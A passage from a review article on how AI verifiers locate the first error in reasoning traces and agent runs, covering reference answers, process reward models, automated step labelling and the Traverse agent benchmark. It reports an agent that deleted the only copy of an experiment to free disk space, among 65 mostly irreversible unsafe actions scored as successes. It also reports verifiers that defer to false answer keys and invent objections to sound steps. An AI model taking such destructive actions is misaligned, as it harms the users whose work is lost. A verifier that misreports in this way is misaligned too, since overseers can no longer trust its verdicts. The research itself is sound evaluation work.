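| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Random choice | 18.3% | | | 9.5% | | |

The models already had the information that each solution was wrong, so comparing final answers could not have added to it. The gains from the reference are therefore gains in locating the error. For these models, all of which are now old, the gains were modest. Even with the full reference solution, GPT-4o misidentified the step with the error in more than half of the PRM800K cases.

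The corrected version usually helped more because it was easier to compare with the faulty solution. In a problem about kitchens on a space station, the faulty solution has six steps and introduces an unknown *x*, while the reference solution takes three steps and never uses *x*. The two share no intermediate result until the faulty solution's fourth step. A corrected version keeps the original method, so it should match the faulty solution up to the error, and the verifier only has to find the first difference.

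A model that has changed the right line has in effect already located the error, even though no one has asked it for a step number. Some of the gain may also come from the extra writing, since writing the correction let the models reason in text, while the other two prompts asked only for a step number.

The method fails when the correction is bad. People who checked a sample judged only 70% of Qwen2.5-Math's corrections to be sound, compared with at least 93% for the other five models. In one case, Qwen2.5-Math left the original mistake in place and made false deductions later to reach the reference answer. It could do the faulty step correctly when it solved the problem from scratch.

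Proofs are another way to test whether a worked solution helps with the reasoning, because a proof question usually states the conclusion. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that o3 overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points when it had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick, as references, the known solutions most similar to the proof it was grading. This raised the correlation with human grades from 0.66 to 0.71 on one set of competition proofs and from 0.60 to 0.70 on another. They did not try giving the grader a dissimilar solution, so the result supports using a reference but does not show that the similarity mattered.

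### Solving a problem and locating an error in it

Srivatsa and colleagues found that models were only slightly better at locating errors in problems they could solve. The correlation between solving a problem and locating the error in a wrong solution to it was at most 0.134 across all models and conditions, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. For GPT-4o on PRM800K with no solution supplied, it was 0.06, which implies that GPT-4o located the error only about seven percentage points more often when it could solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Math solved 87% of the PRM800K problems, more than any other model, but located 22% of the errors.

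They also trained a classifier to predict which errors a model would locate. Whether the model had solved the problem contributed only 1.1% to the predictions, while the similarity between the faulty solution and the supplied one contributed 17.9%. This method tends to underestimate the importance of yes-or-no features such as the first, so the correlations are better evidence.

A better solver may still be a better verifier overall. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt maths problems and then judge 100 solutions to them, half of which were wrong. The strongest model, which the paper does not name, solved 93% of the problems and placed the first error within one sentence of the human label in 82% of the wrong solutions. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B each solved about two-thirds of the problems, but Qwen3 came within one sentence in 68% of the wrong solutions and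 Gemma in only 39%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially when two similar solvers differed this much.

### What the final answer adds

The most detailed test of a bare answer uses Yeadon and colleagues' 237 physics traces. By their labels, 130 have a right answer and no error, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer despite an error. Eight verifiers first judged the traces blind, meaning without the reference answer:

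| Verifier | Faulty traces flagged | Clean traces passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |

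Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could clearly check much of this reasoning without help. The bottom three were little better than a coin toss. (Yeadon and colleagues had accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed labels, too few to explain its lead.)

The verifiers then judged the same traces under other conditions. Averaged over all eight, the results were:

| What the verifier received | Balanced accuracy | Exact step named |
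|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden | 61.4% | 19.6% |
| The whole trace, blind | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The trace and the right answer, described as unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| The trace and the right answer, certified as correct | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Its own blind verdict, then the certified answer and a chance to revise | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Giving the verifiers the correct answer raised balanced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and exact localization by 11.8. Much of the localization gain came from flagging more traces. When the verifiers flagged a faulty trace, they named the exact step about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it. Having the answer also raised the share of faulty traces flagged too late from 20.9% to 34.7%, and late flags are the ones that spoil backtracking. The verifiers may have been working backwards from the trace's wrong answer, though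 the experiment can't confirm this.

Certification improved detection almost entirely on traces with wrong answers, where it raised the share that verifiers flagged by 29.9 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, which was close to chance when blind, flagged 96.2% of these traces with certification, almost as many as Fable 5 (98.8%). On traces with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0). That fall could be due to chance, but a gain close to 29.9 points is very unlikely.

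A verifier can get a high headline score with little reasoning. A program that simply flagged every trace whose answer differed from the reference would catch 83 of the 107 faulty traces and pass all 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 88.8%, higher than Fable 5's blind score, although it would miss every error in traces with right answers and could never identify the faulty step. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at traces with right answers, where comparing answers doesn't help, certification raised the verifiers' average balanced accuracy from 58.6% to 59.7%.

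The 24 right-answer traces with errors are the weakest part of the evidence. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them, and only two had a failure in the main argument. In one of those two, part of the question was whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered that the frequency goes down because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. Two traces are too few to show how often verifiers miss a flawed argument that reaches the right answer. The result mostly concerns errors that a reader might reasonably consider minor, although the instructions told the verifiers to report them.

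*PRIME* has a larger set of lucky answers, meaning right answers with flawed derivations, taken from 2,530 expert-labelled responses to university-level science and maths questions. All the verifiers had the reference answer. Four models built for verification caught between 4.7% and 11.9% of these flawed derivations, and gpt-oss-120b caught 45.9%. The specialised models' low scores are unsurprising, since such models mostly learn to compare final answers. The score of gpt-oss-120b is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues kept only responses on which this model gave inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts, which made a score near 50% likely.

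### Certifying the wrong answer

Right-answer and wrong-answer traces may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To control for this, Yeadon and colleagues left each trace unchanged and swapped the answer they told the verifier was correct. They left out one of the eight verifiers, Kimi K3, because they could not set its temperature to 0.

In the first swap, the verifiers checked 82 wrong-answer traces after being told that each trace's own wrong answer was correct. Their flagging rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. Even the two best verifiers flagged far fewer of these traces than they had with no answer. Fable 5 fell from 83.3% to 19.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.1% to 26.8%.

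The false certificate even made verifiers drop errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a verifier had named the exact faulty step when blind. It passed the trace in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

The second swap used 50 clean traces. For each, the researchers certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 cases where a verifier newly flagged a trace, it placed the error in a middle step that the researchers had labeled sound, rather than in the conclusion. A person reading one of these reports would see an objection to a specific step and might not suspect that a bad answer key had caused it.

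Only 24 of the 154 traces with right answers contained any error, so a match with a reliable reference is good evidence that a trace has no errors. But a right answer can still follow from faulty reasoning, and the verifiers' prompt included a warning about this. Reference answers are also wrong often enough to matter. Of the 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the faulty answers for the questions they kept before running the main tests, but few benchmark users would check this carefully.

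False worked solutions do similar damage. When Han and colleagues gave their verifiers a wrong solution instead of a correct one, the strongest model's accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones fell from 92% to 81%. Qwen3-32B fell from 91% to 60%, and Gemma from 93% to 51%. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) found that false solutions pushed models' marks further from human marks but left the ranking of the answers intact. A class ranking could therefore look sensible even when the individual marks were wrong.

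Verifiers don't always defer to the reference answer. On factual questions, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models graded reliably when a replaced reference agreed with their own answer, but tended to ignore it when it contradicted that answer. Perhaps models defer when they have no firm answer of their own, which would be common on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and rare on well-known facts. That would also fit the strongest solver's resistance in Han and colleagues' test. Nobody has checked this by measuring a verifier's confidence in its own answer before showing it a false one.

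### When the verifier works out its own answer

A verifier that isn't given the reference answer can still compare answers, because it can solve the problem itself. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using maths solutions with correct answers but deliberately damaged reasoning. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. The verifier had to reserve full marks for flawless solutions.

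All nine reasoning models tested could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They were much worse at detecting that something was wrong in the damaged solutions. OpenAI's o1 did so for 25.2% of them, GPT-5 for 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best, for 83.4%. On an easier selection of the problems, 195 people solved 80.8% and noticed 74.5% of the flaws.

In their written reasoning, the models often solve the problem first and then either overlook the flaw in the solution they are checking or excuse it. One circular solution gave a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" as the reason Jeff must have 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. Astra's reading was generous but not absurd, because the solution did include the fact that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles.

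Whether some of these flaws count as errors also depends on convention. Models did worst when a step was missing, and people were close to chance on those solutions too. Yeadon and colleagues' rules for the physics traces don't count a missing derivation as an error. The scores therefore overstate how often the models would accept a false statement.

To test whether the right answer caused the failures, Sun and colleagues took solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted. They replaced the models' internal activations for the answer with those for the answer plus one. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed to "invalid". This shows that the verdicts depended on the answer, but it is weaker evidence that a right answer hides earlier flaws, because the new number no longer followed from the steps. Even a verifier that ignored the reference and read line by line would have had a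 new error to find.

### How to test and use a verifier that has the answer

A test of whether a verifier can check reasoning should include a condition without the reference answer, report results separately for traces with right and wrong answers, and report localization separately from detection. Otherwise a high score may mean only that the verifier can compare two answers. Yeadon and colleagues also suggest repeating the test with a swapped answer, which requires no new traces. If the verdict on the same trace changes, the verifier is relying on the answer as well as the reasoning. Even without the reference answer, a strong verifier may find the answer itself, so the test also needs enough traces that reach the right answer by a bad argument.

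Someone who has a reliable answer should use a program or a simple comparison to check whether the trace's answer is right. The verifier is then needed to find the faulty step in traces with wrong answers and to check the reasoning behind right answers. When looking for the faulty step, it makes sense to get the verifier's verdict before showing it the answer, because that order located errors best on the physics traces. If a full solution is available, the model can first use it to correct the faulty trace with as few changes as possible, and someone can check that the correction is sound before relying on it.

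When a trace's answer is correct, the verifier's blind verdict should stay on record, because the revised verdict may leave out real errors that the verifier had found. When verifiers learned that the answer was correct, they withdrew many false alarms but also some correct flags. Compared with asking them to reconsider, revealing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41.4 percentage points on clean traces and 18.9 points on traces with a real error.

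## Training a separate verifier to locate errors

Researchers can train a verifier on problems with known answers, then use it to check new problems, whose answers are rarely available. They collect traces, label the faulty steps and train a model to find such steps in traces it hasn't seen. Tyen and colleagues point out that a separate verifier can be small and take little compute to train. It also works with any model that writes traces, including commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

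### The first small classifier

Tyen and colleagues tested the idea with PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than the version of PaLM 2 that wrote the traces in BIG-Bench Mistake. They trained it on four of the five tasks and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each task. Their comparison was with the larger PaLM 2 in the whole-trace format. The last column adds its best score in any of the three formats:

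| Held-out task | Small classifier | PaLM 2, whole trace | PaLM 2, best format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | 55.7% |
| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% | 38.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Closing brackets | 33.6% | 11.0% | 17.9% |

The classifier beat the larger model, PaLM 2, on four of the five tasks, but on only three when PaLM 2 is scored using its best format. The largest gain, on brackets, may not be real because the two models may have been scored on different traces. The classifier's 33.57% matches 331 correct out of the full set of 986 bracket traces, but no whole number of correct answers out of the 592 that PaLM 2 judged would give that score. A verifier that always answered "no error" would score 34% on the full set.

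Word sorting is better evidence that the skill transfers between tasks, because the classifier scored about twice the 11% that always answering "no error" would score. That is still far below the 60% to 70% at which backtracking began to help on most tasks. Tyen and colleagues suggest that more training data may be needed.

### Labels without human readers

Human labels are slow to produce. Math-Shepherd, a method published in 2024, replaces the reader with repeated attempts to finish the trace. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe how it works. A model receives the question and the first *t* steps, and writes the rest *k* times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, which gives the prefix a score:

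*c*ₜ = number of right completions ÷ *k*

If three of eight completions are right, the score is 0.375. A "soft" label is this score. A "hard" label is 1 if any completion is right and 0 otherwise, so here it would be 1.

Math-Shepherd does this after every step. Luo and colleagues' own method, OmegaPRM, saves work by using binary search, which halves the range of possible locations each time. Suppose that a 32-step trace has a wrong answer and its first error is at Step 21. If the completions behave ideally, the search runs as follows:

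| Round | Steps kept | Any completion right? | Error must be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | Yes | Steps 17–32 |
| 2 | 1–24 | No | Steps 17–24 |
| 3 | 1–20 | Yes | Steps 21–24 |
| 4 | 1–22 | No | Steps 21–22 |
| 5 | 1–21 | No | Step 21 |

With eight completions per round, the search takes 40 completions, while testing all 32 prefixes takes 256. In general, the number of completions grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*, where *k* is the number of completions per round and *M* is the number of steps.

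OmegaPRM also keeps the completions and searches the wrong ones for further errors. It favours wrong completions from prefixes with a high success rate, because these probably contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. Luo and colleagues used this method to produce more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

The verifier trained on these labels helped Gemini Pro raise its score on a set of competition problems from 51% to 69.4%. But the higher score comes from a weighted vote over many answers, so it doesn't show how well the verifier located errors or how much it added to the vote.

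### When completions point to the wrong step

Luo and colleagues assume the completions produce no false positives or negatives. But a model can continue from a faulty step and still reach the right answer, by correcting the error, ignoring it or guessing. The search then treats the faulty prefix as sound and looks for the error too late in the trace. A model can also fail from a sound prefix because the rest of the problem is hard, which makes the search look too early.

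A hard label counts a prefix as sound if at least one completion succeeds, so sampling more completions makes it less likely that a sound prefix is labeled faulty but more likely that a faulty one is labeled sound. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time from a sound prefix and 5% of the time from a faulty one. With eight completions, the sound prefix is mislabeled 43% of the time and the faulty one 34% of the time. With 32 completions, the error rate falls to 3% for the sound prefix but rises to 81% for the faulty one.

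Wrong verdicts do more harm in a binary search, because a single one excludes the true location from all later rounds. If each verdict has an independent 90% chance of being right, a five-round search gets them all right only 59% of the time.

Using a better model to write the completions does not solve this. It fails less often from sound prefixes, but reasoning models are good at recovering from a single wrong step, as von Recum and colleagues showed. Completions locate the point after which a particular model stops reaching the answer. As Subhnil and colleagues found, that point often comes late in a trace, and many wrong traces have little chance of success even from the start. Completion labels are therefore most useful for problems the model can sometimes solve and errors it rarely recovers from.

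Completions can't replace a trained verifier in everyday use either. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that checking by completion requires the true answer, and that one training example from a large search of this kind can take up to 20 million tokens and cost hundreds of dollars. A verifier trained on the results can judge a new trace without the answer.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual way to label steps once the search has found a first error, which is to mark every earlier step as correct and every later one as incorrect. This may further distort the verifier's labels because, like *AutoPRM*'s labeling, it marks true statements after the error as mistakes.

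### Giving each step a score

A process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1. To locate the first error, a program flags the first step that scores below a threshold, often 0.5. If no step scores below the threshold, the program reports no error.

Most such models learn to judge each prefix separately. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, link the judgements together. Their model, RSP, estimates two probabilities for each step: the "break" probability *α*ₜ that the step spoils reasoning that was valid until then, and the "repair" probability *β*ₜ that it fixes reasoning that was invalid. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t*, then

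*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − *α*ₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)*β*ₜ

Suppose the reasoning is valid with probability 0.95, and the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. The probability of validity falls to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.20, so RSP flags this step. If the model then corrects itself, the probability can rise again.

This link lets the final answer teach the model about earlier steps. RSP learned from a fifth of the human-labelled traces in PRM800K and from a larger number of traces labelled only by outcome. Gan and colleagues compared it with other ways of using the same kinds of data. They measured F1 on ProcessBench, and also how often each verifier's favourite among 8 to 128 answers was right:

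| Verifier and its training labels | Locating errors (F1) | Choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Outcome copied to every step | 37.6% | 73.9% |
| Human step labels and the verifier's own guesses | 2.1% | 66.1% |
| Human step labels and outcome at the last step | 61.5% | 73.6% |
| RSP, outcomes only | 56.2% | 74.2% |
| RSP, human step labels and outcomes | 65.8% | 74.4% |
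| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with much more step-level training data | 70.5% | 74.1% |

Choosing a good answer and finding a bad step are different skills. A verifier trained with each solution's outcome copied to every step as its label was almost as good as RSP at choosing answers but much worse at locating errors. A verifier meant for backtracking should therefore be judged by how well it locates errors, not by how well it chooses answers.

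The verifier that scored 2.1% was trained partly on pseudo-labels. On traces without step labels, it treated its own predictions as true whenever they were at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. An F1 this low means that it either located only 1% to 2% of the errors or passed only 1% to 2% of the clean traces, so the training had probably collapsed. One likely reason is that Gan and colleagues used pseudo-labels from the beginning, before the verifier had learned much from the human labels. The result is a reason to avoid training a verifier on its own predictions of where errors are, but it isn't evidence against completion labels, which depend on known answers. The comparison doesn't include a verifier trained on completion labels under the same conditions.

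More surprisingly, RSP trained on outcomes alone located errors about as well as the verifier trained only on human step labels. It had more traces to learn from, and another reward model had filtered out doubtful cases. Still, the result suggests that outcomes contain more information about where errors occur than a verifier can extract when each outcome is copied to every step as its label.

Removing the repair probability lowered the location score only from 65.8% to 64.5%. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they contain almost no examples of a model recovering from one.

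### Writing out a verdict

A verifier can instead write out its reasoning about a trace before judging it. He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, argue that this usually requires the verifier to be able to solve the problem. To avoid that, they prompt a reasoning model to use clues in the trace itself. For a trace with a right answer, the verifier:

1. finds a step where the trace admits a mistake, for example with "wait" or "I made a mistake"
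2. looks back for the earliest step that caused it
3. judges each step in between.

The verifier judges steps more crudely when a trace has a wrong answer. It marks any step that reappears in the model's final write-up as flawed and treats the rest as uncertain. In the theatre-ticket problem, if the write-up used all four steps, the verifier would mark all four as flawed, including the true statement that ten child tickets cost £50.

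He and colleagues designed these verdicts as rewards for training reasoning models, and report no test of how well the verdicts locate errors. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved by 6.67 percentage points on a 30-problem competition, equivalent to solving two more problems. They acknowledge that the step-by-step judging is quite unstable because the verifier was not trained for the task.

Written verdicts from a strong reasoning model seem to be more accurate than step scores on difficult material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores steps, fell from 78.3% on ProcessBench to 37.3% on the Olympiad-level proofs in Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 reached about 70% or more. But written verdicts from GPT-4.1 and other ordinary models scored below 37.3% on those proofs, so the underlying model's ability probably matters more than the form of the verdict.

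Step scores can also become less reliable as the reasoning goes deeper, as *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports for a process reward model. A threshold that works well at Step 3 may be wrong for Step 30, so a developer should check it separately on early and late errors.

### Agreement with successful traces

In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question 20 times and compared the steps of each trace with those of traces that reached the right answer. They assigned high confidence to steps that fit the successful traces and low confidence to steps that did not. The simpler version compares the meaning of individual steps, while the other trains a small network that also accounts for how steps depend on each other.

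Results are given as AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen sound step gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen faulty one. Chance is 0.5. On questions that require combining several facts, the trained network scored 0.62 on first errors made by Llama 3.1 8B, 0.79 on those made by a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and 0.68 on those made by Phi-4-reasoning.

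Asking a model how likely a step was to be true did little better than chance, with scores of 0.40 to 0.53 across three sets of questions. The model's uncertainty about its next words was sometimes more useful, and matched the trained network's score of 0.68 on Phi-4-reasoning's first errors.

People then checked 50 wrong traces from each of two models. They judged the lowest-confidence step to be wrong in 30 of Phi-4-reasoning's traces and 40 of the DeepSeek-trained model's. These are good results for a method that doesn't analyze the argument, but every trace contained an error. Even an error-free trace has a lowest-confidence step, so a user would still have to decide whether anything was wrong. Between 15% and 22% of the steps in the lowest-confidence fifth were correct.

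Known answers matter here too, because they determine which traces count as successful. When Liu and colleagues replaced the known answers with the majority answer, the score over all steps hardly changed for Phi-4-reasoning but fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama. Llama's majority-answer traces overlapped with the correct ones only about 28% of the time. If most attempts share a mistake, using the majority answer gives that mistake high confidence.

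### Signals inside the model

Zhao and colleagues looked for reasoning errors by examining the computation that produced each step. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with components whose features people can interpret, then made a graph for each step showing how those features influenced one another and the output. They trained a classifier to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones using only statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features.

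| Task | AUROC of the graph method | Best other method | Sound steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| True/false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Grade-school maths | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The last column shows how a verifier with a high AUROC of 0.92 would perform in use. With a false alarm rate of 37% per step, it would pass only 10% of clean five-step traces, assuming false alarms are independent across steps. A less sensitive setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

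The classifier also transferred badly to new tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on grade-school maths. After training on grade-school maths, it scored 0.46 on logic, which is below chance. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each.

The graph can sometimes show why a step failed. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied by 7 too early. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and switched it off. The model then added the remaining 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They repaired another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two repairs don't show that the method works generally, and Zhao and colleagues say it takes too much computation to be a practical verifier. For now,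 it is mainly useful for studying errors.

### Flagging too late and too early

All these verifiers must trade missed errors against false alarms. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff mathematically. A verifier makes a soundness mistake if it flags a step after the first error or finds no error in a faulty trace. It makes a completeness mistake if it flags a step before the first error, or any step in a correct trace. As in backtracking, late flags usually do more harm than false alarms, which often lead only to another attempt at the step.

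In one model of verifier training, the verifier sees reasoning traces one at a time, guesses where the first error is, and then learns the true location. It starts with a list of possible rules for judging steps, one of which is perfect. If rejecting a correct step counts the same as accepting a wrong one, the verifier can take a majority vote among the rules that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a verifier that starts with 1,024 rules makes at most ten mistakes.

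A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake (flagging an error late) can accept a step only if every remaining rule accepts it. Each false alarm may eliminate just one rule, so 1,024 rules can lead to 1,023 false alarms. Balcan and colleagues prove that allowing one soundness mistake reduces the worst case to at most 44 mistakes in total, and allowing two reduces it to at most 18.

The reason is clearest when each rule rejects exactly one trace and accepts all others. A perfectly cautious verifier has to reject every trace that might be the bad one, and learns little each time. A verifier allowed one late flag can accept every trace until the bad one appears, then identify the right rule from that single mistake.

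The same theory shows how a verifier can help a weak model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a good next step, and a problem needs 20 steps. On its own, the model gets them all right about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, it succeeds 98% of the time.

Even a few soundness mistakes, where the verifier accepts a bad step, spoil this gain. If the verifier accepts every good step but also 5% of the bad ones, about one accepted step in 21 is bad, and only 38% of completed traces are free of errors. Reducing the 5% to 1% raises that share to 82%. So when retries take little compute, it makes sense to set a process reward model's threshold above the value that gives the best F1, and let the system answer "I don't know" when it runs out of tries.

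Balcan and colleagues also prove that the source of the training traces can matter. When a verifier wrongly rejects a good step, it may change what the model writes next, and training traces collected only with a perfect judge won't include those responses. In their example, the model responds to a wrongly rejected step by proposing a bad step that hardly ever appears otherwise. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Developers can guard against it by labelling traces from the new verifier's own sessions, including those where it rejected good steps.

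The guarantees assume that a perfect rule exists and that the judge always knows the first error. These assumptions are reasonable for word sorting or a puzzle with fixed rules, but doubtful for Yeadon and colleagues' physics traces, where annotators often disagreed about which step was wrong.

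## Locating the first mistake in long agent runs

Each step of an AI agent's run has a thought (the model's reasoning), an action (such as a command), and an observation (what the environment returns). The run is still a trace, but it can last for hundreds of steps, which creates more chances for false alarms. Observations can also expose mistakes that the model never noticed, such as when a test fails.

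Some actions also have effects that backtracking can't undo. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) acknowledges that this limits its own method, which repairs an agent's trace and stored memories.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run still counted as a success on the benchmark. The paper's safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. The ordinary step labels marked more than half of these actions as correct.

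### Judging a step by what the agent knew

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a Linux command line, 565 on fixing real software projects and 102 on analysing biological data. They call the command-line tasks "computer use", although the agents typed commands and did not operate a screen and mouse. A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes the state of the task, not a passive look at a file.
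- It is wrong on the evidence that the agent had at that point.
- It sends the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The second condition rules out judging the agent in hindsight. Suppose a bug report names the wrong file. An agent that edits that file makes no mistake if nothing it has seen points to another file, but it does make one if it keeps editing after a test shows that the fault is elsewhere. The third condition can't be meant literally, because 343 runs with a labelled mistake went on to solve the task.

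Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. Agreement was much higher than on Yeadon and colleagues' physics traces. But the annotation tool, at least for the science runs, displayed the right answer and suggestions from language models, so some of the agreement may come from annotators seeing the same hints.

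The resulting benchmark, Traverse, has 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. Mistakes appear in 306 of the 600 software runs, 541 of the 721 terminal runs and 38 of the 102 science runs. The median first mistake comes at Step 14 in software runs and Step 7 in terminal runs.

Searching for the first mistake leaves out many failures. In the full collection, 588 of the failed runs (43%) had no single mistake that the annotators could label.

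### Recovering without noticing

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, a language model that read the agent's later reasoning found no acknowledgment of the mistake. Agents that did notice the mistake usually did so because the environment had printed an error message.

These averages combine domains with very different results. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. If a software agent edits the wrong function, the project's tests fail, and the agent can try other edits until the tests pass without recognising the first edit as a mistake. A terminal agent that realises it has set up a server wrongly may have no test to check whether its next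 attempt is better.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, and Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast as directional. The software labels may also include milder mistakes, because 44% of successful software runs contained a labelled mistake, compared with 23% of successful terminal runs.

Comparing runs within each domain gives better evidence that finding and fixing mistakes are separate. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. Terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. Pooling the domains makes noticing look harmful because most noticing happened in terminal runs, where recovery was rare either way. Noticing might still help if agents mainly notice the more serious mistakes, which are harder to fix.

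The models Tyen and colleagues tested needed to be told where an error was to fix it. A test suite shows only whether the code passes, but it does so after every attempt. The software agents could often repair their work using only those results, while the terminal agents could rarely recover just by noticing they had made a mistake.

### Six models look for the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues gave six models the runs and the definition of a mistake, and asked for the first faulty step. The table shows how often each model named the exact step in the faulty runs, and how often it came within three steps:

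| Model | Software: exact | Software: within three | Terminal: exact | Terminal: within three | Science: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
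| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

No model found the first mistake in even a third of the software or terminal runs. Scores were higher on the science runs, but the faulty ones average only 12 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on software, partly because it flagged only 31.7% of the faulty runs as faulty. GPT-5.5 flagged 97.8% of the faulty terminal runs but usually named the wrong step.

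Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, but the detection scores are less impressive than they look. Three-quarters of the terminal runs contain a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would have an ordinary F1 of 86%. The six models scored between 82% and 88%. On the software runs, flagging everything would score 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 70%. On the terminal runs, GPT-5.5's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 80% of the runs without a mistake.

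Scores can be low even when the labels aren't in dispute. *VERSE* (2026) reports a test on 1,354 runs, each with one fault planted at a known step. The supervising model listed the right type of fault among its candidates 98.7% of the time but named the exact step only 36.9% of the time. Some of the misses were off by only one step. When the fault was a deleted edit, the model named the exact step in 4.4% of cases and was within one step in 87.8%.

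Researchers can also vary how they ask a model to find the mistake, as they did in the 2023 test. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an early benchmark for failures in teams of agents, had models read the whole log at once, judge it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half they thought contained the mistake.

### A small verifier trained on the labels

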